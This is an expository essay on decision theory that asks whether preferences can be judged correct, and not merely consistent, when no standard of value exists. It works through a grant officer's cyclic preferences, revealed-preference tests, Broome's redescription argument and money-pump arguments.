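# Consistent and Correct Preferences When There Is No Standard of Value to Check Against

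## Consistent preferences, correct preferences and the missing standard

To have a preference is to rank one option above, below or level with another. Decision theorists, who study rational choice in philosophy and economics, assess preferences mainly by whether they agree with one another. This property is called consistency or coherence, and an observer can test for it using only a record of what a person chose. A preference is correct, by contrast, if it agrees with whatever determines which option is better, supposing anything does.

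Many everyday judgements have a ground truth, a record of right answers that exists independently of the judgements themselves. A forecaster who predicts rain can check the next day whether it rained. Value judgements seem to have no such record. Nobody keeps a list of which outcomes are really better than others, and according to several philosophical views, nobody could. Whether a person or a machine can still get better at judging value, or only become more consistent, depends on how consistency and correctness are related.

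### Preferences, utilities and axioms

In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) defined preference in terms of choice. Loosely, a person prefers f to g if they would take f when they had to take one of the two and had no other options. Savage wanted to infer preferences from decisions rather than from answers to introspective questions. He admitted that the method has a gap, because a person who is indifferent between f and g also has to pick one. A tester could reveal the indifference by adding a tiny bonus to one option and seeing whether the choice follows it, but the tester would already have to know what counts as a tiny bonus. Buchak notes in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, that most philosophers now think the link between preference and choice is looser than this.

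A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a higher number always goes with the preferred option. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 7 and 0. Only the order matters until risk comes in. Under expected utility theory, rational agents rank risky options by probability-weighted utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome x, and u(x) is its utility. An even chance of tea or water is worth 2 on the first scale, the same as coffee, but 50 on the second, far more than coffee, so the two scales now describe people with different preferences.

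We can work out these numbers from a person's preferences among lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if those preferences obey a short list of axioms, formal rules that consistent preferences are said to obey, then there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the person prefers. The preferences determine everything about this function except its zero and unit, which are arbitrary. Buchak describes a continuing dispute over whether the numbers measure anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. Whether or not they do, the theorem takes the person's preferences as its input, so the utility function is not evidence that those preferences are the right ones to have.

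Two of the axioms matter most in what follows.

- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers a dog to a cat also prefers an 11% chance of a dog to an 11% chance of a cat, in the example that The Big Questions, an economics blog, gives in *the noble savage* (2010).

In the general form of independence, a person's preference between two lotteries does not change when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. In the pet example, the third lottery is an 89% chance of nothing.

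The standard theory also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. This is a stronger assumption than it seems for preferences about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and who may have no undiscovered ranking of the two.

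### A grant officer's cycle

Suppose a grant officer at a charitable foundation can fund one of three programmes. Programme A prevents ten deaths among elderly people. Programme B restores sight to fifty people. Programme C gives four hundred children a year of schooling.

She compares them in pairs. She prefers A to B, because a life matters more to her than a lost sense. She prefers B to C, because blindness is worse than a missed year of school. And she prefers C to A, because the four hundred children have most of their lives ahead of them and the ten old people do not. A sensible person might give any of these reasons, but together the three preferences form a cycle. No utility function fits them, since u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) would make u(A) greater than itself.

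Cycles of this kind arise easily when a different feature decides each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each pair, the other colours tie. These preferences form a cycle even though the agent does not misperceive any of the balls.

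An observer could detect the cycle in the officer's preferences from three recorded choices, without any opinion on what sight or schooling is worth. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a paper on the moral judgements of AI systems, gives this as a reason to test structure first, since one can look for cycles in a system's behaviour without committing to any moral theory. The paper treats structural properties such as the absence of cycles as a floor, a condition that a system has to meet before it can follow any set of values. But two colleagues can both meet this condition and disagree about every comparison, as when one ranks the programmes A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A.

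### Coherence and correspondence

Kenneth Hammond argued that psychologists who study judgement had split into two camps with different criteria of good judgement. One camp asks whether judgements cohere with one another and with the rules of logic and probability, while the other asks whether they correspond to events in the world. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, largely accepts the distinction but applies it to criteria rather than to camps, since both camps use both criteria. Dunwoody also separates coherence within one person, which a test of transitivity measures, from agreement with norms that other people accept, such as Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

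The same ability can be judged differently depending on the criterion. In word problems, people often neglect base rates, that is, how common something is to begin with, and so fall short of Bayes's theorem. Dunwoody and two colleagues had people predict events over 200 trials, with a point for each correct prediction, followed by 100 trials without feedback. In those later trials, people followed base rates 69% of the time if doing so had scored 10% better than the alternative, and 26% of the time if it had scored 10% worse. By the standard of correspondence, they had learned something useful. But the experimenters could award points because they had designed the task and determined which predictions were correct, and no one can do the same for the grant officer's preference for A over B.

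Coherence and correspondence are related. Dunwoody quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's example of someone who gives a coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they are wrong for any ordinary coin. Baron also points out that perfectly calibrated judgements, those that match the actual frequencies, must be coherent. Incoherence is therefore a sure sign of an error, but coherent judgements can still be wrong in many ways.

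A system can be highly consistent without being accurate, as Feng (2026) shows in *JevBench*, a benchmark for AI models that answer questions with probabilities. Feng checked 21 models against 50 laws of probability and choice, for example that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The best model scored 83.9 out of 100. A dummy that ignored its input and spread its probability evenly over the permitted answers scored 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance. The dummy's poor accuracy is easy to detect because the benchmark's cases have right answers, so accuracy can be scored separately from consistency. A ranking of grant programmes has no such accuracy score.

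Part of the officer's thinking can be checked against the facts. A clinical trial could test whether programme A prevents ten deaths, and she may have the number wrong. Dunwoody also proposes assessing a judgement by how well it serves the judge's goals, a criterion borrowed from philosophical pragmatism. If the foundation had told the officer to prevent as many deaths as possible, we could assess her choice by that goal. But she has to decide how much preventing deaths should count against sight and schooling, and how well she achieves a goal doesn't show whether it is the right goal.

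### What "no ground truth" can mean

The claim that there is no ground truth on values can mean at least three things, and what a check on the officer could achieve depends on which one is meant.

On the most sweeping reading, no fact makes A better or worse than C. A preference between them could not then be tested for correctness, and more evidence would not help, because there would be no fact for it to support. The officer's only possible faults would be preferences that clash and false beliefs about what the programmes do. David Hume's position, in Buchak's account, comes close to this, because he holds that we can call a person irrational for choosing means that do not serve her ends, but not for the ends themselves.

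A more cautious speaker may mean that one of the programmes really is the best, but there is no way to find out which. The officer's preferences are then right or wrong even though nobody can mark them. Checking them for consistency can still reveal errors. If "better than" is transitive, her three preferences cannot all be correct, so the cycle proves that at least one is wrong but not which. A consistent ranking might still be wrong from top to bottom. Under this reading she could improve with practice, but it would be hard to show that she had.

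The phrase may also mean only that there is no standard outside the agent. On this view, the agent's own attitudes determine what makes one option better, perhaps through what she would want if she were fully informed and had thought it through. A standard then exists, and one can check some of her attitudes against others, such as her quick pairwise choices against her settled convictions. This is easier than consulting a hidden fact, since one can interview her, inform her and give her time. But if practice or feedback changes her convictions, the standard changes along with the judgements it was supposed to test, and the two may fit better because of a change in either.

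Buchak faces the same choice in her survey when she asks what would make a utility function reasonable, as opposed to consistent. The question might be whether the strength of a person's desires matches what would in fact satisfy her, which is a standard found in the person, or whether it matches the good, which is a standard outside her. Which reading is true is a matter for metaethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what value judgements are about. The officer's record of choices cannot settle it, because the record would look the same whichever reading is true.

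### How a choice can go wrong

Economists face this problem when they ask whether a government should ever correct people's choices for their own good. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information as the chooser, fully knew the chooser's objectives and could optimise perfectly would have chosen differently. They prefer "improvable" to "mistake" because a shortcut that saves mental effort can be sensible for the person who takes it and still be improvable.

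In their model, a person picks an action x from a set of available actions X. Each action leads to consequences with certain probabilities, F, and the person's true objectives, u, rank these prospects. The best choice is the x whose prospect ranks highest under u. A person's actual choice can differ from the best one in three ways.

| Failure | In the model | In the grant officer's case |
|---|---|---|
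| Characterization: misunderstanding the options | She takes the options to be Z rather than X, or their consequences to be G rather than F | She thinks programme B restores sight to five hundred people |
| Judgement: having the wrong objective | She pursues v rather than u | She gives schooling less weight than her true objectives would |
| Optimization: failing to pick the best option by her own objective | She misses the option that ranks highest | She overlooks one programme when she makes the final choice |

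A flawed process can still land on the right option by luck, so none of these failures proves that the choice itself was wrong.

Misunderstandings are the easiest to document, because one can ask people what they think the options are. Failures of optimization are harder to detect. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that failures of judgement can be proved objectively, although the model defines them exactly. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they place too little weight on health. One could show that the drinkers never thought about health, held false beliefs about the risks, or did not grasp what those risks mean for the length and quality of life. But each of these would be a misunderstanding of consequences rather than a failure of judgement. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further facts could show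 that this judgement is mistaken.

Regret does not prove a failure of judgement. If the officer funds C and later says that she gave too little weight to the dying, she shows only that her objective today differs from the one she acted on. Somebody still has to say which of the two was hers. The model assumes that the standard is the person's own objectives, but the doubt does not depend on this assumption. If the standard were a fact independent of her, failures of judgement might be widespread, and an investigator would have just as little evidence of them. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that diagnosis should concentrate on the other two failures, as their experiments with risky choices do.

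### Savage's two senses of error

Savage had already met the difficulty himself. In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices. The first was between half a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of two and a half million, an 89% chance of half a million and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage took the certain money. The second was between an 11% chance of half a million and a 10% chance of two and a half million. Savage took the 10% chance at the larger prize.

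No utility function allows both. Writing the prizes in millions, and subtracting 0.89u(0.5) from each side of the first comparison, gives

0.11u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from each side of the second inequality gives the same inequality reversed. Savage had violated a principle of his own theory that is closely related to independence.

He then pictured the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the first eleven matter. On those eleven, both situations offer the same choice between a sure half million and a 10-to-1 chance of two and a half million. Savage found that he preferred the sure half million, reversed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error. In one important sense, he wrote, "preferences, being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", yet "in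 a different, more subtle sense they can be". He gave the example of a man buying a car for 2,134.56 dollars who is tempted to add a radio because the extra 93.85 dollars seems trifling next to the total. The man reflects that if he already owned the car he would never pay that much for a radio, and realises he has made an error.

Savage did not say what makes the second thought the right one. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, observe that the "error" in both stories is a particular preference, for the radio or for the larger prize, and not the clash between preferences, so something has to single that preference out. A preference can be false in the ordinary way if it is a judgement about what is better for the person, but if it is a comparative desire, calling it an error may mean only that the person, on reflection, does not identify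 with it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, make the subtler sense measurable in an experiment. They count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the full implications of the axiom and of the choices. This definition needs no standard outside the chooser, and it implies that someone who understands the conflict and keeps both preferences has made no mistake. Savage accepted something similar about his own principle. He wrote that anyone who still held a conflicting pair of preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon the principle or modify it.

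## What a consistency test can and cannot show

Savage found the conflict in his own preferences by comparing two choices with an axiom. An observer can do the same for anyone, given a record of which options the person had each time and which one they took. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this record is enough, because the observer also has to decide when two options count as the same.

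### Tests on a record of choices

The simplest test is to look for cycles among pairwise choices, like the grant officer's. Choices from larger menus need another test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person obeys it if, once they have picked x when y was available, they never pick y when x is available. If the officer funds programme B from the full list of three, then funds A instead of B after programme C drops out, those two choices break the weak axiom. Her original cycle does not break it, because she compared each pair of programmes only once, so economists also use stronger axioms that rule out cycles of any length.

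To test independence, the tester has her choose between A and B, then between a 50% chance of funding A and a 50% chance of funding B, and checks whether she switches.

How much a pass shows depends on the number of comparisons. Three options make three pairs. Leaving ties aside, each pair has two possible answers, so a person can respond in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Of these, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 are transitive, one for each possible ranking. The other two are the officer's cycle and its reverse. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair therefore has a three in four chance of passing.

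| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Chance that a coin-tosser passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

Passing a large test is good evidence that the person is not choosing at random. It is much weaker evidence that they are weighing the options, since an officer who always funds the programme whose name comes first alphabetically will pass a test of any size.

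A failed test can also be misleading. People do not always give the same answer twice, so experimenters often repeat each comparison and look at which answer is more common. Suppose the officer ranks the programmes A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A on two-thirds of days each. Her majority answers form a cycle, even though her preferences are transitive on every single day.

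Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that anyone who reports intransitive preferences needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. They reexamined data from Amos Tversky's 1969 study and more than 20 others, on people and on animals. They found that the data from many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices are compatible with a chooser who switches among transitive rankings.

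### Measuring near misses

Long records of real purchases usually contain some violation, so a yes-or-no test soon becomes uninformative. *Are consumers rational?* takes up the economist Hal Varian's point that the interesting question is whether people come close to maximising a utility function. The usual measure of closeness is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the record has no violations.

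Suppose the officer has $10,000 a year to spend on eye operations and school places, and the prices change between years.

| Year | Price of an operation | Price of a school place | What she buys | What the other year's purchase would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $200 | 20 operations, 40 places | $8,000 |
| 2 | $200 | $100 | 40 operations, 20 places | $8,000 |

In each year she could have bought the other year's package and had $2,000 left over, so each choice seems to reveal that she prefers that year's package to the other. The two choices conflict. To calculate the index, we shrink the budget in these comparisons by a common factor until the conflict disappears. If we count only the packages that cost less than 80% of what she spent, the other year's package is excluded in both years, so her index is 0.8.

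Her score does not necessarily mean that she wasted a fifth of her money. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) defends a related reading, in which the index measures how much more a person spends than they need to reach their utility targets. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the interpretation of the index as waste. He also shows that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still get a better score, which is a serious problem if we want to use the index to rank people by how rational they are.

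The calculation also relies on an assumption about value. The officer's two purchases conflict only if she would rather have used the spare $2,000 than not. Someone who did not care how many people she helped could have made both purchases without conflict. Most economists would assume that helping more people is better, but they can't infer it from the two purchases.

### Three ways to repair a cycle

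Once the officer knows about her cycle, she can become consistent by reversing any one of her three comparisons.

| Comparison she reverses | New ranking | What she now has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | Sight for fifty people matters more than ten elderly people's lives |
| B over C | C, A, B | A year of school for four hundred children matters more than sight for fifty people |
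| C over A | A, B, C | Ten elderly people's lives matter more than a year of school for four hundred children |

Each repair puts a different programme first, but each keeps two of her original comparisons, so she cannot choose among them by counting changes. Transitivity rules out the cycle but allows all three repairs. To choose one, she has to answer her original question of how much life, sight and schooling matter relative to one another.

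Economists face the same difficulty when they try to repair a record automatically by searching for the utility function that fits it best. According to *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024), minimising the standard measures of misfit usually does not yield a best-fitting utility function. The paper proposes deriving a robust preference relation from the data instead. The three repairs of the officer's ranking do not agree on any pair, so keeping only what they share leaves nothing. If she had also ranked a fourth programme below each of the others, all three repairs would keep it last. So a record with a cycle can still support some conclusions about what the person prefers, though not about how the options in the cycle rank against each other.

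### Why an agent with opposite values also passes

Repairing every conflict also leaves many different sets of preferences possible. For any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function u, there is an opposite agent that ranks them by the expected value of −u. The opposite agent prefers L to M exactly when the first agent prefers M to L, because changing the sign of every utility changes the sign of every expected utility. The opposite agent also satisfies all four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

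1. Completeness: if we turn all the first agent's rankings round, every pair still has a ranking or a tie.
2. Transitivity: suppose the opposite agent prefers L to M and M to N. Then the first agent prefers N to M and M to L, and so it prefers N to L. The opposite agent therefore prefers L to N.
3. Continuity: if the first agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is level with M. The opposite agent prefers N to M and M to L, and for it too, the same mixture is level with M.
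4. Independence: the opposite agent has the reverse of the first agent's preference both before and after the mixing, so if the first agent's preference does not change, neither does its own.

An official who wants people to go blind, and who trades off risks of blindness consistently, therefore does as well on these tests as one who wants them to see. Adding more axioms of the same kind does not distinguish the two. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, lists a monotonicity condition, under which someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with a better chance of A. An agent who prefers B to A meets the same condition by preferring a gamble with a better chance of B.

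A tester can separate the two agents by adding a rule such as "more money is better", which the opposite of a person who likes money will break. But this rule is about what is worth having, and the tester has to supply it. The same symmetry makes it hard to infer an agent's goals without assuming something about how competently it pursues them.

### Asking a decision-maker for a model

Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, propose applying coherence tests to people who make decisions for others, such as fund managers and governments. Such a person may reach her decisions by intuition, advice or guesswork, but afterwards she has to produce a single model of the uncertainty she faced that justifies all of them.

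In their example, a fund manager considers two possible long-run effects of global warming. One investment yields 1 unit of utility in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third yields 0.4 in both. She picks the third. If she thought the first state had probability p, the first investment's expected utility would be p and the second's would be 1 − p. At least one of those is 0.5 or more, which is greater than 0.4, so no single probability justifies her choice.

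A skeptic can make the point with the investor's own valuations. If she picked the safe investment because neither of the other two was worth more than 0.4 to her, he can build a package that holds one unit of the safe investment and shorts half a unit of each of the others. By her valuations this package is worth at least zero, yet it loses 0.1 in both states.

She can reply that nobody knows the probability, so she considered every value from 0.4 to 0.6 and judged each investment by its worst case. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. Under it, all three investments are worth 0.4, so she may pick the safe one. Her decision is coherent by this second standard, though not by the first. The second standard still excludes some sets of valuations. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that a set passes unless the skeptic can find a losing package that sells short at most one investment, whereas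 under the first standard he may sell short as many as he likes.

The tester therefore has to choose a standard of coherence before testing anyone. Even then, a pass doesn't show that someone's goals or beliefs are reasonable, because Gilboa and Samuelson take the utilities as given and put no limits on beliefs. They remark that some beliefs would make a pre-emptive strike on Mars the best option. They suggest that one could add limits, for instance by letting a government weigh national income against inequality in various ways but not count the president's chances of re-election. This would catch a corrupt official whose decisions are perfectly consistent, but only because somebody had decided that re-election should not count.

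### Broome's argument from finer descriptions

These tests all assume that the observer can tell when the same option comes up twice. The philosopher John Broome argued, against moderate Humeans, that we cannot assume this without judging which preferences are reasonable. As he defines the terms in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), all Humeans believe that no preference is irrational on its own, and moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Anyone who thinks we can check consistency without any view on value is relying on the moderate position.

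Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Offered Rome or home, Maurice stays at home. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. He seems to have a cycle, but he can explain it. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and his ranking becomes

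home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering).

This ranking has no cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs the argument that Broome bases on it.

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among Rome, mountaineering and home seem rational, yet they form a cycle.
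3. He does not really violate transitivity, because his preferences among the more finely described options are transitive.
4. If every finer description is legitimate, however, transitivity no longer excludes anything.
5. We can avoid this in two ways. We can refuse to treat some outcomes as different, or we can require people to be indifferent between some outcomes that do differ.
6. Moderate Humeans cannot accept either remedy, since both amount to condemning certain preferences on their own.
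7. Moderate Humeans therefore have to become extreme Humeans, for whom any pattern of preferences is acceptable.

Counting confirms the fourth step. Five options make ten pairs, and 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choice are transitive. If we describe each option partly by what the person turned down to get it, the five options become twenty, each appearing in only one comparison. No cycle can form, so all 1,024 patterns pass. The grant officer could pass the test in the same way by insisting that funding A instead of B is a different act from funding A instead of C.

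Under Broome's first remedy, two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his second, the outcomes may count as different anyway, but Maurice must be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational. With either rule, the tester has to judge whether it is reasonable to care about looking like a coward, because the same record of choices passes the test only if it is.

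Amartya Sen reached a similar conclusion without discussing Humeans. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that we cannot determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021) retell in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, a guest chooses first from a plate of cakes. She takes the medium piece when there is also a small and a large one, but the small piece when there is only a small and a medium one. Her choices break the weak axiom, but only because she is polite and never takes the largest piece. In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the added option reveals something about the host. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed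 Preference and External Reference*, accepts Sen's conclusion but argues that it does not undermine the standard theory.

### Replies on behalf of the moderate Humean

The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position by asking what Maurice actually cares about. If Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how the two are related, the finer description is accurate and he is consistent. If he failed to notice the cycle, or noticed and did not care, he is irrational, even though a clever observer could invent an excuse for him. Dreier's test is to ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home having turned down Rome. Nobody could face that choice, but Maurice may still have a preference about it.

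Mamou objects that this test can check the wrong option. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and gets homesick in Rome only when she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's, but her case requires splitting the description of Rome, which a question about two ways of staying at home will not reveal. One could ask about every option in every context, but that would require many more questions about impossible choices.

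Mamou rejects Broome's sixth step. Decision theory, he argues, starts from a description of the problem that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if he says the short description is complete, but not if he says the longer one is, and he cannot say both. Moderate Humeans have a view about what is rational once the description is fixed, and they can leave the choice of description to another theory. This protects them from Broome's argument as stated, but Mamou does not offer that other theory, and he allows that an anti-Humean might win the argument over how to choose the description.

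Baccelli and Mongin compare three rules for deciding when outcomes differ. The first is Broome's. Under the second, outcomes differ if the agent actually has a preference between them, and under the third, they differ if their properties differ in ways that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin favour the second rule but admit that it is hard to apply. In the choices that Allais put to Savage, for instance, some philosophers have redescribed winning nothing as "nothing, with regret" in the first pair and plain "nothing" in the second, so that Savage's original choices no longer clash. It is far from obvious that an ordinary chooser would recognise this distinction as her own.

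They also object that, after this kind of redescription, the axiom applies to nothing in the example, so the choices satisfy it only because they cannot violate it. The redescription may be selective too. If regret matters, it should also count when the cautious gamble wins and the chooser sees that the riskier one would have paid more.

Sen's examples and the case of Maurice show that an observer must know what the chooser cares about, so a record of choices is not enough by itself. They do not show that the observer must also know what is worth caring about. An observer who follows Dreier can ask Maurice whether he minds looking like a coward without having any opinion on whether he should.

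Some cases make this answer harder to accept. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people considered a disease that would kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble, although the numbers were the same. If someone sincerely insisted that "200 saved" and "400 dead" were different outcomes and that the difference mattered to them, they would pass Dreier's test. They would fail under Broome's rules if the difference gives no reason for a preference, and many people will find that result more plausible. But a tester who fails them on this ground is judging what can reasonably matter, which goes beyond checking consistency.

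The observer also has to decide which choices belong to the same record. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim describes an experiment in which students compared a job paying $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the second. Later, the experimenters asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as attractive as the first job, and most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first. Each answer is consistent within its own task, so the conflict appears only if the observer puts both answers in the same record.

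If preferences must cohere across all possible decisions, the students were inconsistent. Kim argues that this demands too much of human beings, because they would need attitudes towards every possible state of the world in complete detail. He instead starts by requiring coherence within a single decision problem, then adds more limited requirements across problems. The students' reversal is not a fault if preferences only have to cohere within each problem.

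### Ties and options that nobody can rank

A person can also produce a cycle without conflicting preferences. Suppose the officer thinks the three programmes are equally good and picks at random each time. Two of the eight patterns are cycles, so she will look inconsistent a quarter of the time. With five equally good programmes, she will look inconsistent 88% of the time. A tester can avoid this by letting her declare a tie.

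Ties can make her fail a consistency test even when she declares them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the cup before. A drinker who prefers coffee without sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but strongly prefers the first cup to the last. This violates the transitivity of indifference. The cause seems to be the drinker's limited palate rather than confusion about what they like.

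Incomparability is different from a tie. Wedgwood uses Broome's example of someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the church. Neither seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. If they were, raising the army salary by $500 would make the army the better choice, just as Savage's tiny bonus breaks a tie. The raise does not seem to do that.

Such a person's choices can easily form a cycle. She takes the better-paid army post over the ordinary one. She has no preference between the church and either army post, so she might pick the church over the better-paid post on one occasion and the ordinary post over the church on another. Of these three choices, only the first expresses a preference, which is for more money over less.

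The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in preferences that further reflection would fill in exactly one way, gaps that it could fill in several ways, and gaps that it could not fill. A tester who forces a choice gets an answer in all three cases and cannot tell from the answer which kind of gap there was.

Decision theorists who accept gaps in a person's preferences use a weaker test. They ask whether the preferences she does have could be extended to a complete and consistent ranking. Wedgwood gives another reason to weaken the test, which is that the theorems that derive a utility function require preferences over infinitely many lotteries, and people have finite minds. But there may be many such extensions, each with its own utility function, so a person who passes may have no single utility function that describes her.

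### Wedgwood's critique

Wedgwood thinks the careers example reveals a deeper problem for Humeans. He asks what kind of mental state a preference would have to be for the axioms to apply to it, and considers three candidates.

The first is liking. People often like someone's company because the person is witty and dislike it because the person is callous. These mixed feelings are not irrational, so likings need not form a consistent ranking.

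The second candidate is choice. Wedgwood allows for ties by separating the options a person considers eligible from the one she picks. Offered only the ordinary army post and the church, she considers both eligible. When the better-paid army post is also available, the ordinary post becomes ineligible but the church remains eligible. She therefore ranks the church above the ordinary post only when the better-paid post is available, and no fixed set of utilities can represent both attitudes. One could treat the ordinary post as a different option in each case, but then the same outcomes would no longer appear in many different lotteries, as the theorems require.

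That leaves judgements of value, but a simple belief that A is better than B isn't enough to guide choice. Someone might think it slightly more likely that A is a little better than that B is far better, and still sensibly choose B. This choice depends on expected goodness, which is the goodness of each option averaged over the possibilities according to their probability. Rankings by expected goodness are automatically transitive because they compare numbers. Wedgwood concludes that rational people maximise expected goodness, and that the theory needs neither preference nor utility.

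A Humean can question the list of candidates. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking that accounts for everything the person considers relevant. He admits that this is not the everyday meaning of the word. Wedgwood replies that Hausman never makes clear how such an evaluation differs from a judgement of value. If Wedgwood is right, the officer's cycle shows that she was not consistently following any estimate of how good the programmes are.

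## Whether inconsistency is a reason to change one's preferences

The usual argument for the grant officer to change her cyclic preferences is that they can cost her money and bring her nothing in return. Philosophers call the scheme that exploits her a money pump, because a trader can keep taking payments from the same person.

### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a new professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a large difference. The professor starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap.

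| Swap | He gives up | He receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

The professor now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. For this to work, the professor has to

- accept every swap to a contract he prefers, if the price is low enough,
- judge each offer on its own, without looking ahead, and
- care about the money he loses.

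The second premise fails if the professor looks ahead. He knows that if he holds B, he will pay to get back to A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him with A and $60 poorer. He would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so he stops after one swap, having paid for a contract he prefers to the one he had.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works even on people who look ahead, provided that the exploiter is persistent. It required the victim to go on trusting his future rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed that requirement. In Gustafsson's later version, the exploiter asks for the money first. Suppose the dean offers to leave the professor alone with contract A for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap from A to B,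 and if he refuses that too, a free swap from A to C. The professor reasons backwards:

1. At the last stage he would take C, which he prefers to A.
2. At the middle stage he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B.
3. Refusing to pay at the start therefore leads to B, and he prefers A less $20 to B.

So he pays $20 to keep a contract that he already had. With enough extra stages, Gustafsson can raise the bill above $1 million.

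The professor might deny the first premise and refuse to trade. Gustafsson doubts that he really prefers C to A if he would never pay anything for it, since someone who prefers one option to another should be willing to pay at least a small amount to get it. A more careful policy is to refuse any offer that could end in an outcome he would never pick from the full list. He would never pick A minus $20 from a list that includes A, so he refuses the dean's offer. Gustafsson answers that, by the professor's own prediction, refusing leads to B, which he likes even less than A minus $20.

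A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. If the professor is resolute, he decides at the start to keep A and then refuses every offer, including C at the last stage. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit such a person. A resolute chooser rejects an unstated premise of the backward reasoning, that only the options still open should affect a choice. Gustafsson considers three explanations for the professor's refusal of C. If the professor still prefers C, he is acting against his own preference. If making the plan changed his preference, he no longer has the cycle, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If he has come to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, Gustafsson considers that irrational, because the professor's reasons for the plan no longer apply.

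This last answer relies on a view about what it is reasonable to care about, which Gustafsson admits is a departure from a purely formal theory. He needs a similar view to stop the professor from treating "A less $20, when I could have kept A for free" as a separate outcome, much as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. So a moderate Humean who wants to condemn cycles without condemning any single preference gets less help from the money pump than it first seems to offer.

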